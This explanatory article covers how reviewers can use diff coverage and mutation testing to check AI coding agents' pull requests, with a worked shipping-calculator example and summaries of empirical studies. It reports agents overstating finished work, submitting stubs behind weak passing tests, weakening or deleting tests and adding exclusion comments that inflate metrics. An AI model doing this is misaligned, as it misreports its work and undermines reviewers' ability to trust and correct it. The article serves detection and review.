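# Using test coverage and mutation testing to find hollow code and weak tests in the work of AI coding agents

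## What coverage and mutation testing measure

Code coverage records which parts of a program run during its automated tests. Mutation testing makes copies of the program, puts one small deliberate fault in each copy, and counts how many of the copies fail at least one test. Programmers developed both methods to judge the quality of tests. People who use AI coding agents can also use them to look for work the agent left undone, but this is harder because neither tool has a record of what the agent should have built.

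A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it treats the task as complete. In a shared project, it normally submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they join the main code. Agents' pull requests often include tests, and *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that this has become more common over time. A reviewer may therefore have little to go on beyond the agent's own report that the feature is finished and passing tests that the agent also wrote.

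### Passing tests and finished work

An agent's report on its own work is weak evidence by itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in a sample of 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents with records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The 69.3% figure covers only false claims that users caught, and the ones they missed may differ.

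Several of these overstated claims came with passing tests. In one session, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests for matching indexes passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but for some tables the code returned before the step that restored the indexes. In another session, a rebuilt plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds but hung when the user tried it with the real services. The test had used a mock, a stand-in for a real component that returns replies set by the test.

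*AgentSWE* (2026), a study of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found that the records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. Six of the contradicted reports were on building something from scratch, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Based on this small sample, it is reasonable to believe an agent that says something is missing, but to check the work of one that says it has finished.

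*SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark built around incomplete client requirements, includes this warning in its instructions to the agent: "Passing public checks does not establish that all requirements are complete." Benchmark designers can use held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works, but reviewers of everyday code seldom have any.

### A shipping calculator

A small example makes the problem concrete. An online shop asks an agent for code that follows these rules:

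- Shipping costs 5 euros up to 2 kg, and 2 euros for each extra kilogram.
- The price doubles outside France.
- The code refuses weights of zero or less.
- Orders above 100 euros ship free.
- The code checks addresses against the postcodes the shop serves.

The agent delivers two functions:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, country):
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
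    cost = 5
    if weight > 2:
        cost += (weight - 2) * 2
    if country != "FR":
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost


def is_deliverable(address):
    return True
```

It also delivers three tests, and all of them pass:

```python
def test_cost_in_france():
    assert shipping_cost(1, "FR") is not None


def test_cost_abroad():
    assert shipping_cost(5, "US") > 0


def test_address():
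    assert is_deliverable("1 Main St")
```

The existing arithmetic is correct. A 5 kg parcel to the United States costs (5 + 6) × 2 = 22 euros. But the free-shipping rule is missing, and `shipping_cost` couldn't apply it because it doesn't receive the order's value. The address check accepts every address.

The tests would also pass with a lot of wrong code. The first passes for any value other than `None`, Python's marker for "no value". The second passes for any positive price, so charges of 1 euro and 22 euros would both pass. The third checks for the only value that `is_deliverable` can return.

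### What each tool counts

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur at least once. For example, `if weight > 2` has two outcomes, so the tests need both a light parcel and a heavy one to cover them. Diff coverage is line coverage for only the lines that a change adds or modifies. It suits reviewers because older, well-tested code can't raise the figure for the change.

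None of these figures depends on what a test checks. Removing the assertions from the three tests above and leaving only the function calls would not change any of the figures. They do not measure the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is right. The oracle is usually an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if some condition does not hold.

Mutation testing also measures the oracle. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus or a deleted statement. The tool runs the tests against each mutant. The mutant is killed if at least one test fails, and it survives if every test passes. In the shipping code, a mutant that halves the foreign price instead of doubling it would charge 5.50 euros for the American parcel. The tests would still pass because 5.50 is more than zero.

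The raw mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants. The normalized score counts only the mutants on lines that the tests run, so it separates poor checking from missing coverage. A reviewer can usually learn more from the list of surviving mutants than from either score, because each survivor shows a line and a change to it that made no test fail.

Some surviving mutants are harmless. Changing `weight > 2` to `weight >= 2` leaves the price the same at every weight, because a parcel of exactly 2 kg is then charged for zero extra kilograms. This is an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (2011), Jia and Harman exclude equivalent mutants from the score. They also point out that no automatic method can find all of them, so the score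 a tool reports will generally count some.

A coarser variant, function emptying, removes the whole body of a function or replaces it with a constant. Researchers call this extreme mutation. A function is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none of them fail when a tool empties its body.

### Three faults behind a passing run

Tests can pass even when some of the code has never been executed. In the shipping example, no test sends a weight of zero or less, so the line that rejects such weights has never run, and the agent's tests give no evidence that it works. Coverage finds this fault directly, and it takes the least computation of the checks because it needs only one run of the tests.

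Tests may also run the code but check very little, which coverage cannot show. The blogger kqr (2026) gives an invented example in *Killed any mutants lately?* A man copies a script of fewer than 15 lines that splits expenses among friends. He writes four test cases, reaches 100% branch coverage, sees every test pass, and then gets wildly wrong sums when he uses it. Mutation testing can expose this fault because each surviving mutant is a known change to the code that the tests failed to detect. Such gaps seem to be common in real code too. kqr reports mutation scores below roughly 40% on every real codebase he has tried, though this is only one programmer's experience.

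There is some large-scale evidence that agents write tests of this sort. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files from agents' pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, and classified the checks in the added lines. 80.2% of the sets had a weak oracle or no explicit one. That number probably makes the tests look worse than they are, because an edit that adds no assertion may belong to a file that already has plenty. Among newly created files, which have no earlier assertions, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

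Their categories fit the shipping tests quite well. The check for a value other than `None` and the bare true-or-false check of the address both count as weak. The test for a price above zero counts as a strong oracle because it is a comparison, although a reviewer learns almost nothing about the price from it. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect an equality check but can't determine whether it checks the right property.

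Banik and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results don't show that agents test worse than people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-supported and human-authored work within each repository, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories and adjusting for the size of the change. The tests added in agent-supported pull requests were more likely to have an oracle (odds ratio 1.71). In the 95 repositories that the researchers could build, they detected no difference in how well the two groups covered their changes to production code. In pull requests that changed only tests, coverage was 11.1 percentage points lower for the agent-supported group, but that result comes from 11 repositories.

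Both studies can be right. Developers had taken part in the agent-supported work that Milanese and colleagues counted, and had accepted all of it, so the weakest tests may never have reached their sample. Having an oracle is also a weak requirement, and all three shipping tests meet it. The better reason to check an agent's tests is that the reviewer did not watch the work and must rely mainly on the agent's account of it. This reason applies even if people write equally weak tests.

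The remaining fault is requested behaviour that is hollow or missing. A hollow implementation is code that looks like the requested feature but does not do what was requested: a hard-coded answer, a part that nothing calls, or a stub, which is a function that returns a fixed value in place of the real logic. `is_deliverable` is a stub, and the free-shipping rule is missing.

Even a careful reader can have trouble deciding what counts as a stub. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels a function as incomplete if it has an empty body, raises a "not implemented" error, or returns a value beside a comment such as "TODO". A function that returns a constant without such a comment does not automatically count, since the programmer may have intended the constant. Nothing in `is_deliverable` marks it as unfinished, so a reader can tell only from the request.

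Coverage and mutation testing take the code and the tests as input, but not the request, so they can expose hollow code only indirectly, for instance when no test runs it. Here a test does run the stub, and the missing rule has no lines to run or mutate.

### Fifty years of mutation testing

*Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch) traces mutation testing to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971. The founding publication is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which observed that tests that catch simple errors are often effective at catching much more complex ones. The paper called this the coupling effect, and it is why a tool needs to make only tiny changes to the code. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) describes a second assumption, that a competent programmer who understands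 the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct, but this does not hold when an agent skips a whole requirement.

For decades, hardly anyone outside research used mutation testing. Even a small program yields many mutants, and each needs its own run of at least some of the tests. Offutt and Untch blamed this heavy computation, along with weak economic incentives for strict testing and the failure to make unit testing (testing small pieces of a program in isolation) part of ordinary development. Jia and Harman still listed computation and the human effort of sorting out equivalent mutants as obstacles, though they thought the method's reputation for being resource-intensive was partly out of date.

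The return to mutation testing began before agents wrote much code. Google had been using it for more than six years when *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* came out in 2021. Google's system creates mutants only in the lines a developer has just changed, and shows some of the surviving mutants during code review. *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) describes a different approach at Meta, where a language model writes a few realistic mutants aimed at one kind of fault, such as a leak of private messages.

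AI-written code then gave developers a new reason to use mutation testing. In its Technology Radar, a regular rating of software techniques, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) placed mutation testing under "Trial" in April 2026 and moved it to "Adopt" in November. In the November entry, Thoughtworks argues that the growing volume of AI-generated code and tests makes coverage easier to inflate with superficial tests. Because mutation testing runs take time, it advises developers to limit them to particular packages or recently changed code. In December 2026, however, kqr still described the method as rarely used and good tools for it as rare.

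## Measuring which of the agent's lines the tests run

A coverage report for a whole project lists thousands of lines, most of which the agent didn't change. A reviewer therefore keeps only the lines the agent added or modified, and runs the test suite twice, with and without the agent's tests, to see whose tests run those lines.

### The two runs

Git, the version-control system behind most pull requests, can list the lines removed and added between two versions of a project. It shows a modified line as one removal and one addition, so the added lines include the modified ones. A coverage tool lists the lines that ran during the tests. The program *diff cover*, listed on PyPI (the public index of Python packages), compares the two lists and reports which added lines ran.

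For a Python project with its code in a folder called `shop` and its tests in `tests`, the check looks like this:

```
# First run: the whole suite, including the agent's tests
coverage run --branch --source=shop -m pytest
coverage xml
diff-cover coverage.xml --compare-branch=origin/main

# Second run: the same, without the agent's changes to tests
git diff origin/main...HEAD -- tests/ > agent-tests.patch
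git apply -R agent-tests.patch
coverage run --branch --source=shop -m pytest
coverage xml
diff-cover coverage.xml --compare-branch=origin/main

# Put the agent's tests back
git apply agent-tests.patch
```

The `--source` option keeps the test files out of the count. It also makes the tool list files that no test loads. Without the option, those files might be missing from the report instead of appearing at 0%. Milanese and colleagues took a similar precaution in their Java study by recording every line that could run, whether or not a test reached it.

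Each run gives a diff coverage figure. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, define it as:

diff coverage = covered added lines ÷ (covered added lines + missed added lines)

Diff coverage counts only executable lines, so it ignores comments and blank lines. When a change touches several files, diff coverage is the total number of new lines the tests run divided by the total number of new lines. If tests run the only new line in one file and none of the 99 new lines in another, diff coverage is 1%, whereas averaging the two files' percentages would give 50%.

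The contribution of the agent's tests is the first figure minus the second. This is a net change and can be negative, because `git apply -R` also restores any test that the agent deleted or rewrote. It can be too high if the agent changed what a function does and updated an old test to match, because the restored version may fail partway through and miss lines it would otherwise have run.

Coverage.py, the Python tool in the commands above, can also record the context in which each line ran, such as the name of the test. A single run then shows which lines only the agent's tests reach. It can't show which lines a deleted test used to reach, so the second run is safer when the agent has edited existing tests.

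Before relying on either figure, the reviewer should check how many tests the run skipped and whether the agent changed the coverage settings. In Python, the comment `# pragma: no cover` excludes code from the count, so an agent that adds it can raise the percentage without writing a test. A project that has never measured coverage needs setup first. GitHub lets an agent do the setup, but its *automatic code coverage setup* page lists cases where the agent will fail, such as a build that depends on private packages.

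### Coverage of the shipping calculator

The bodies of the two shipping functions contain nine lines, and the agent's three tests run eight of them (89%). The tests miss the line that rejects weights of zero or less. The functions contain three decisions with two outcomes each, and the tests produce five of the six outcomes (83%), missing only the rejected weight.

Coverage.py will print slightly different numbers for the same code because it also counts the two `def` lines, which run when Python loads the file. With branch measurement on, it combines lines and branches into one percentage, as Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* explains. Here that percentage is (10 + 5) ÷ (11 + 6), or 88%.

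Line coverage can miss untested branches. If the agent had left out the test for the light French parcel, line coverage would have stayed at 89%, because the American parcel enters both `if` blocks that change the price. Branch coverage would have fallen from 83% to 50%, because no test would have tried a light parcel or a French address. It therefore makes sense to use line coverage to find code that never ran, then branch coverage to find missing branches in the code that did. In Python, Coverage.py detects branches as jumps between lines, so it can't tell whether the tests tried both outcomes of a decision written on a single line, such as `return 0 if free else cost`.

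If none of the shop's older tests touch the new file, the second run gives 0% and all 89 percentage points come from the agent's tests. The agent scores well on this measure, but the measure counts the address stub as fully covered and doesn't count the missing free-shipping rule at all.

The agent's coverage would have been lower if it had written the free-shipping rule without testing it. The rule needs about two more lines, `if order_value > 100:` and `return 0`. If the tests used only orders of 100 or less, the first line would run and the second would not, so the tests would run 9 of 11 lines, or 82%. A reviewer who sets only a minimum percentage gives the agent a reason to leave out the difficult cases.

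### Why the project-wide percentage hides the change

Many projects display a single coverage percentage for all of their code, which is nearly useless for judging one change to a large project. *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution* (Hilton, Bell and Marinov, 2018) points out that in a project of one million lines, a change in the coverage of 100 lines moves the total by 0.01 percentage points. According to Open edX's *Diff-cover*, a change can have 95% diff coverage and still raise the overall figure by only a fraction of a percent.

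In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) compared coverage before and after commits (saved sets of changes) that added tests. In the three TypeScript projects they could run, the largest average change in statement coverage from agent-written tests was 0.072 percentage points. They conclude that agents improve coverage about as much as people do, or more, but a reviewer can't tell from changes this small whether the tests reached the new code.

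Adding tests can also raise total coverage if the total includes the test code itself, most of which runs whenever the tests run. Milanese and colleagues included test code in their total and found that it rose in 59.7% of agent-supported pull requests that changed both code and tests, compared with 49.8% of human-authored ones. They therefore don't take this as evidence that the production code was better tested.

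Diff coverage has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything outside the change. An agent that deletes an old test may leave old code untested without lowering the diff coverage. Hilton and colleagues note that a project's total coverage could stay at 50% while the covered and uncovered halves swap places. If the agent has deleted or rewritten tests, the reviewer should also compare the list of covered lines before and after the change.

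### What happened in 4,882 agent pull requests

Dipongkor and colleagues used the two-run method on pull requests by five coding agents, starting with 1,278 in Java and 7,191 in Python from AIDev, a public dataset. They dropped those that changed no Java or Python file, or changed only comments and in-code documentation, which left 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests.

Of these 4,882 requests, 4,387 changed production code, and only 49.6% of those also changed tests. That share depends on the date. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) reports that the proportion of agent requests with tests grew from 31% to 52% over time. A missing test is also not always a fault, since documentation was the largest category (37.6%) among the Java requests without test changes.

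To measure coverage, Dipongkor and colleagues kept only merged requests from repositories with at least ten agent requests. They could build and measure 10 of the 14 remaining Java repositories and 34 of the 55 Python ones. When a request changed both code and tests, they ran the test suite with and without the agent's test changes.

| Result from Dipongkor and colleagues | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
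| Merged requests with coverage results | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Same share in the median request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Requests that change both code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their average diff coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average diff coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
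| Missed lines in try-catch blocks | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |
| Missed lines that raise an error | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |
| Missed assignments, for comparison | 16.1% of 671 | 63.1% of 9,472 |

In 64.8% of the Python requests, the existing tests ran none of the lines the agent changed, so passing them gave no evidence about the new code. This is partly to be expected, because a new feature has no tests yet unless the developers write tests first.

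On average, the agents' own tests filled part of that gap, but most requests with test changes gained no coverage. The gains were largest for new features, where coverage rose from 39.7% to 87.0% in Java and from 18.3% to 31.3% in Python, though the Java result comes from only 17 requests.

The reasons for this differed between the languages. In Java, the existing tests often ran every changed line already, so there was nothing to gain. In the remaining Java requests without a gain, the agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. In Python, 74.8% of the requests without a gain added tests, but those tests missed the agent's own lines. A reviewer who assumed that the new test files in these requests tested the new code would usually have been wrong, which is the best argument for the second run.

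Tests covered error handling least in both languages, but the evidence is weaker than the reported rates suggest. The Java rate for try-catch blocks, which catch errors and respond to them, is based on 43 lines. The Python sample is much larger, but its tests missed most lines of every common kind, so error handling stands out less. Error handling still seems a good place to look first, particularly as the one gap in the shipping example is also an error path.

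I would be cautious about the very low Python figures. Import lines and function definitions normally run as soon as a test loads the file, yet the tests missed 58.4% of the imports and 54.1% of the definitions that agents added. Some imports sit inside functions, but in many cases probably no test loaded the file at all. The agents may have added scripts that nothing uses. Some tests may also have crashed early because the researchers' machines lacked a service or package. Dipongkor and colleagues don't report how many of the tests passed.

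The study has other limits. Its coverage results leave out requests that reviewers rejected, which may differ from the ones included. The Java repositories that the researchers could build were much smaller than the rest (a median of 29,000 lines against 102,000). OpenAI's Codex wrote about three quarters of the requests in the initial sample, so the results are weak evidence about the other four agents. The dataset dates from 2025, and newer agents may test their work better.

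### Comparison with people

It is hard to know whether these figures are bad without a human comparison, which Milanese and colleagues provide for Java. In pull requests that changed both code and tests, the test suite ran 51.3% of the production lines added with agent support and 48.1% of those added by people alone. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with coverage of agent-supported lines being anywhere from about 3 points lower to about 9 points higher.

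This 51.3% and the 86.1% in the table can both be right, because the studies calculated them differently. The first figure is a statistical estimate for a typical repository among the 95 that Milanese and colleagues could build. The second is a plain average over 64 requests from 10 repositories, and includes 14 documentation requests whose few code changes already had 97.1% coverage. The two studies also attribute coverage to the agent's tests differently. Milanese and colleagues credit a new test with every new line that it runs, even if an older test runs the same line, so their figure for contributed tests doesn't measure how much those tests increased coverage.

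Poorly tested changes are an old problem. Bailey and Cadar (2025), in *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems*, followed nine C and C++ projects, including Git and Vim, through a combined 78 years of development. Overall coverage rose in most of the projects, yet many individual changes were poorly tested or untested. Smaller changes had higher coverage. Milanese and colleagues saw the same pattern in human-authored Java changes, where estimated coverage of new lines fell from about 61% for 10-line changes to 42% for 1,000-line changes.

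No single coverage figure is the right target for every agent's change. Milanese and colleagues found that the difference between agents and people varied widely between repositories, with no consistent direction. It is fairer to compare a change's diff coverage with that of recent changes of similar size in the same project. The list of missed lines is more useful than the percentage, because a reviewer can act on it.

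### Reading an uncovered line

The reviewer has to find out why a line is uncovered before asking the agent for anything, because adding a test is the right fix in only some cases. A few uncovered lines are harmless, as the discussion of false alarms explains.

Often the line is on a path that the tests never take, although they run the lines around it. With the refused weight, the tests evaluated the condition but always got the same answer. In such cases, the reviewer should ask for a test and state the expected result from the original request, such as that weights of 0 and −1 must both cause an error. If the agent works out the expected result from its own code, the test will confirm whatever the code does. For error handling, the test also has to cause the failure, for example with a mock database whose connection fails.

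*Change And Cover* (2026) presents a technique that uses a language model to write additional tests for the lines of a pull request that existing tests don't run. The reviewer still needs to read what each test checks, whether a person or a model wrote it.

If a whole function or file is uncovered, the agent may have written it but never connected it to the program. The reviewer can search the production code for the function's name, and if it appears only where the agent defined it, probably nothing calls the function. The search isn't conclusive, because some frameworks find and call functions through a configuration file or a naming rule.

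In this case, asking for a test of the function makes things worse, because the agent will write a test that calls the function directly. The lines will then count as covered, even though the function still does nothing for the user. It is better to ask which user action leads to this code and request a test that starts from that action. For the shipping calculator, that test would place an order and check the total on the bill.

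The same reasoning applies to functions the agent has already tested directly. Coverage from those tests doesn't show that the program uses the functions, but the run without the agent's tests can hint at whether it does. If the shop has older tests that place orders and none of them reach `shipping_cost`, the checkout may not be calling it, or the tests may not go through the part of the checkout that calculates shipping.

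Finally, the line may have run in a process that the tool wasn't measuring. Programs often start other programs, such as a background worker that sends emails. Coverage.py's *Managing processes* warns that coverage must be started in these subprocesses too. Code that runs in a separate server or container has the same problem. If an existing test already runs the code, the agent should fix the measurement instead of adding another test, then run the suite again and show the line in the new report.

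An agent may also offer this as an excuse for code that never ran. A reviewer can test the claim by making the line crash deliberately and rerunning the suite. If a test that previously passed now fails, it depends on that line. If every test still passes, either the line never runs or the tests don't detect the crash, and the agent still has to show which.

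## Running mutation testing on an agent's change

A reviewer who makes a line crash to see whether a test fails has made one mutant by hand. A mutation tool does this many times over, usually with much subtler changes than a crash, and records the result of each one:

```
run the tests on the unchanged code, and stop if any of them fails
for each place in the chosen code that the tool can change:
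    make that one change
    if the changed program does not build:   record "failed to build"
    else if no test runs the changed line:   record "not covered"
    else run the tests that reach the line:
        if at least one test fails:          record "killed"
        if every test passes:                record "survived"
        if the tests run for too long:       record "timed out"
    undo the change
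count the results and compute the score
```

### Setting up the run

The tests must pass on the unchanged code because the tool counts a mutant as killed whenever a test fails, so a test that was already failing would appear to kill every mutant it ran against. cargo-mutants, a tool for Rust, therefore tests an unmodified copy of the project first. If that run fails, it stops without trying any mutants and returns code 4, which is listed in cargo-mutants' *Exit codes*. Tests that pass on some runs and fail on others also make the results meaningless.

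An agent's tests may pass normally but fail when a mutation tool runs them. PIT's developers, who make a mutation tool for Java, list several possible causes, including a missing setting and tests that pass only in a certain order. If the order is the cause, the reviewer has found a fault in the tests before creating any mutants.

The reviewer then chooses which code to mutate. For the shipping calculator, this could be done with mutmut, a Python tool. If the agent put the calculator in `shop/shipping.py`, the setup looks like this:

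```
# In pyproject.toml
[tool.mutmut]
source_paths = ["shop/"]
only_mutate = ["shop/shipping.py"]
pytest_add_cli_args_test_selection = ["tests/"]

# In the terminal
mutmut run
mutmut browse
```

mutmut keeps its results in a folder called `mutants` and reuses some of them on later runs. Deleting the folder first guarantees a full run.

cargo-mutants can work from the changed lines instead of whole files:

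```
git diff origin/main...HEAD > change.diff
cargo mutants --in-diff change.diff
```

### Making and testing the mutants

Each tool has a set of mutation operators, which are rules for changing code. Common ones include:

- **Comparison:** `<=` becomes `<`, or `!=` becomes `==`.
- **Arithmetic:** a plus becomes a minus, or a multiplication becomes a division.
- **Constant:** 5 becomes 6, or a piece of text becomes empty.
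- **Return value:** a function returns `None` or `False` in place of its result.
- **Statement removal:** the tool deletes a line or a call to another function.

The tools apply these rules differently. PIT's *Basic Concepts* explains that PIT changes the compiled program, so it has no mutated source code to show the reviewer. mutmut can write a chosen mutant into the source file so the reviewer can run it and see what it does. The reviewer should commit the original file first. cargo-mutants mostly replaces whole function bodies, a form of function emptying.

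For languages with no mutation tool, kqr asks a language model to write mutants as patches (files that describe an edit). A script then applies each patch, runs the tests and reverts the patch. He tells the model not to read the tests, so that they don't influence its choice of faults. For agent-written code, it also makes sense to use a fresh session, so that the agent that wrote the code doesn't also choose the faults. kqr also suggests making mutants by reversing small commits that fixed bugs.

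The tools also differ in which tests they run. PIT first records which lines each test runs, then skips the tests that never reach the mutated line and generally starts with the fastest of the rest. cargo-mutants runs all the tests of the package that contains the mutant. A reviewer can set mutmut to ignore tests that reach a function only through a long chain of calls, which makes the run faster, but more mutants survive.

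A mutant can also make the program loop forever, for example by removing the step that advances a counter, so each tool sets a time limit. If a project has a single test that normally takes 10 seconds, the default limit is 16.5 seconds in PIT, 50 seconds in cargo-mutants and 165 seconds in mutmut. A mutant that slows this test to one minute without making it fail would time out in PIT and cargo-mutants, but survive in mutmut.

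### Eleven mutants of the shipping calculator

Eleven mutants are enough to try all five kinds of operator on the shipping code. A real tool would produce a somewhat different list. In the original code, shipping costs 5 euros for the French parcel in the tests and 22 euros for the American one.

| No. | Change | What happens in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `weight <= 0` to `weight < 0` | Nothing, because no test uses a weight of zero | Survived |
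| 2 | `raise` statement removed | Nothing, because the line never runs | Not covered |
| 3 | `cost = 5` to `cost = 6` | The parcels cost 6 and 24 euros | Survived |
| 4 | `weight > 2` to `weight >= 2` | Nothing, because the mutant is equivalent | Survived |
| 5 | `+=` to `-=` | The American parcel costs −2 euros | Killed |
| 6 | `weight - 2` to `weight + 2` | The American parcel costs 38 euros | Survived |
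| 7 | `* 2` to `/ 2` in the price per extra kilogram | The American parcel costs 13 euros | Survived |
| 8 | `!= "FR"` to `== "FR"` | The parcels cost 10 and 11 euros | Survived |
| 9 | `cost * 2` to `cost / 2` | The American parcel costs 5.50 euros | Survived |
| 10 | `return cost` to `return None` | Neither parcel has a price | Killed |
| 11 | `return True` to `return False` | The address check rejects the address | Killed |

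The tests kill three of the eleven mutants, for a raw mutation score of 27%. Leaving out the mutant that no test reaches gives a normalized score of 3/10, or 30%. Line coverage for the same code and tests is 89%.

The pricing tests failed only for the mutants that made a price negative or missing. According to *Reading mutation results and strengthening tests*, a guide from the R mutation testing tool muttest, tests written by language models often check only something obvious about a result, such as that it is positive. The guide gives no data on how often this happens.

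The survivors don't mean that the agent's prices are wrong, only that someone still has to check them.

### Why scores from different tools don't compare

Tools disagree about what to do with a mutant that no test reaches, one that times out, and one that doesn't build or run. Stryker's *Mutant states and metrics* sets out the rules for Stryker, a family of tools for JavaScript, C# and Scala:

mutation score = (killed + timed out) ÷ (killed + timed out + survived + not covered)

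Stryker excludes mutants that cause build or runtime errors from the score. Its developers count timeouts as detected because an automated build containing the mutant would never finish, and someone would notice. Stryker also reports a second score that counts only mutants in code the tests cover.

| | Stryker | PIT | mutmut | cargo-mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test reaches the mutant | Lowers the main score, but not the covered-code score | Separate result, "no coverage" | Skips functions that no test calls, and optionally lines that no test runs | Counts as missed |
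| Timed out | Counts as detected | Separate result | Stops the test run at a time limit | Separate count |
| Failed to build or run | Left out of both scores | Separate results, such as "non viable" | A type checker can optionally remove some of these mutants | Build failures have a separate count, "unviable" |
| Main output | Two percentages | Report with an optional pass mark | List of mutants to browse | Counts and a list of missed mutants |

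PIT's developers define its pass mark as the share of all mutations that are killed. This wording leaves it unclear whether a timeout counts as killed. mutmut can produce a badge with a mutation score, but its README doesn't define the score.

A sample run in the cargo-mutants guide shows how much the score for a single run can vary with the counting rules. Of 14 mutants, the tests caught 9 and missed 2, and 3 didn't compile. One of the two missed mutants was in a function that no test reached. Dividing the caught mutants by all 14 gives 64%. Stryker's main formula leaves out the 3 that didn't compile and gives 9/11, or 82%. muttest's formula counts those 3 as killed and leaves out the mutant that no test reached, which gives 12/13, or 92%.

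The choice of operators also changes the score. mutmut adds 1 to whole numbers, so it would turn `weight <= 0` into `weight <= 1` in the shipping code. The tests would kill this mutant, but only because the French parcel weighs exactly 1 kg. Adding 1 to each of the function's six numbers, one at a time, would add five mutants to the list above, four of which would survive. The score would then be 4/16, or 25%.

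Some tools also skip mutants to save time. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, a 2026 article from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm's tool slither-mutate tries drastic changes to a line before subtle ones. If the tests still pass after a drastic change, the tool skips the subtle ones. This usually loses little information, but it can change the score. In the shipping code, the tests would still pass without the line that charges for extra kilograms, because the American parcel would cost 10 euros. The tool would therefore skip the change from `+=` to `-=` on that line, which is one of the three mutants that the tests kill.

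A score is therefore useful only for comparing runs of the same tool, with the same version and settings, on similar code. A reviewer shouldn't compare the score of an agent's Python change with a target chosen for a Java project.

### A surviving mutant in the Arkis audit

The security audit of Arkis, a blockchain protocol that handles borrowed funds, is a real case in which a surviving mutant led to a serious flaw. The auditors' account appeared in September 2025 in Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch*. They ran slither-mutate on the files under review, and several mutants survived. One of them turned line 33 into a comment, which disabled it:

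```
cmdsToExecute.last().value = _cmd.value
```

This line copies a value from a command supplied by the user into the last command on a list to execute. No test failed when it was removed. The auditors investigated and found that the function used the user's command without validating the number of tokens transferred. An attacker could have manipulated the command to drain funds from the protocol. The auditors recorded the flaw as TOB-ARK-10 and rated it high severity.

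The flaw was a missing check, which the mutant couldn't reveal directly because a tool can't mutate code that nobody wrote. But the missing check concerned the same user-supplied command as line 33, and the surviving mutant gave the auditors a reason to read that code closely. A survivor in an agent's change can help in the same way if the reviewer asks what else the surrounding code should do.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the function or give a coverage figure for Arkis. The article's 100% coverage figure is for an invented function that checks a minimum deposit. The Arkis tests probably did run line 33, because slither-mutate normally starts by replacing a line with a command that aborts the transaction, and it would have skipped the gentler change if that hadn't made a test fail.

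The case shows that a surviving mutant can reveal a serious flaw, but not how often this happens. Trail of Bits makes the tool and sells audits, and the article doesn't report how many of the other survivors revealed no flaw.

### The whole project or only the change

For most reviews, it's better to mutate only the code that the agent changed. PIT's developers say this is usually the most effective way to use mutation testing. It saves time and keeps the surviving mutants relevant, since the agent isn't responsible for gaps in the tests of older code.

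The main exception is when an agent edits existing tests. Suppose a test checked that a parcel costs exactly 22 euros, and the agent changed it to check only that the price is above zero. The test still runs the same lines, so coverage stays the same. If the agent didn't touch the pricing code, a run limited to the changed lines won't create any mutants there either. The cargo-mutants guide includes a caution about this, because the tool ignores changes to tests when it selects which code to mutate from a list of changes.

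When an agent edits existing tests, the reviewer should run the mutation tool on the production files those tests cover, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. If the old tests killed a mutant that the new ones don't, that is good evidence that the agent weakened a check. The same comparison is useful when the agent changes which functions the program calls, because older tests may no longer reach code they used to check.

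The reviewer should also look for places where the agent told the tool to skip code. In Python, the comment `# pragma: no mutate` makes mutmut skip a line, and in Rust, `#[mutants::skip]` excludes a function from cargo-mutants. These are reasonable for some code, such as log messages that nobody wants to test. But if an agent adds one to a pricing function, the tool will not mutate that code, and the reviewer should ask why it was added.

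### A pass mark or a list of survivors

A team can use mutation testing to block a change automatically if too many mutants survive. PIT can fail a build when the mutation score is below a chosen percentage. By default, cargo-mutants is stricter and reports failure if any mutant survives, unless someone has excluded it.

A gate is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. CS SYD's *Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell* (2026) describes a gate its developer built because his coding agent often ignored his instructions about testing or wrote useless tests. He wanted an objective check that the agent couldn't cheat, so he put the rules in a separate repository. However, his tool also accepts notes in the source code that switch off mutations. An agent that can edit the source could presumably add these notes, so someone still has to review them.

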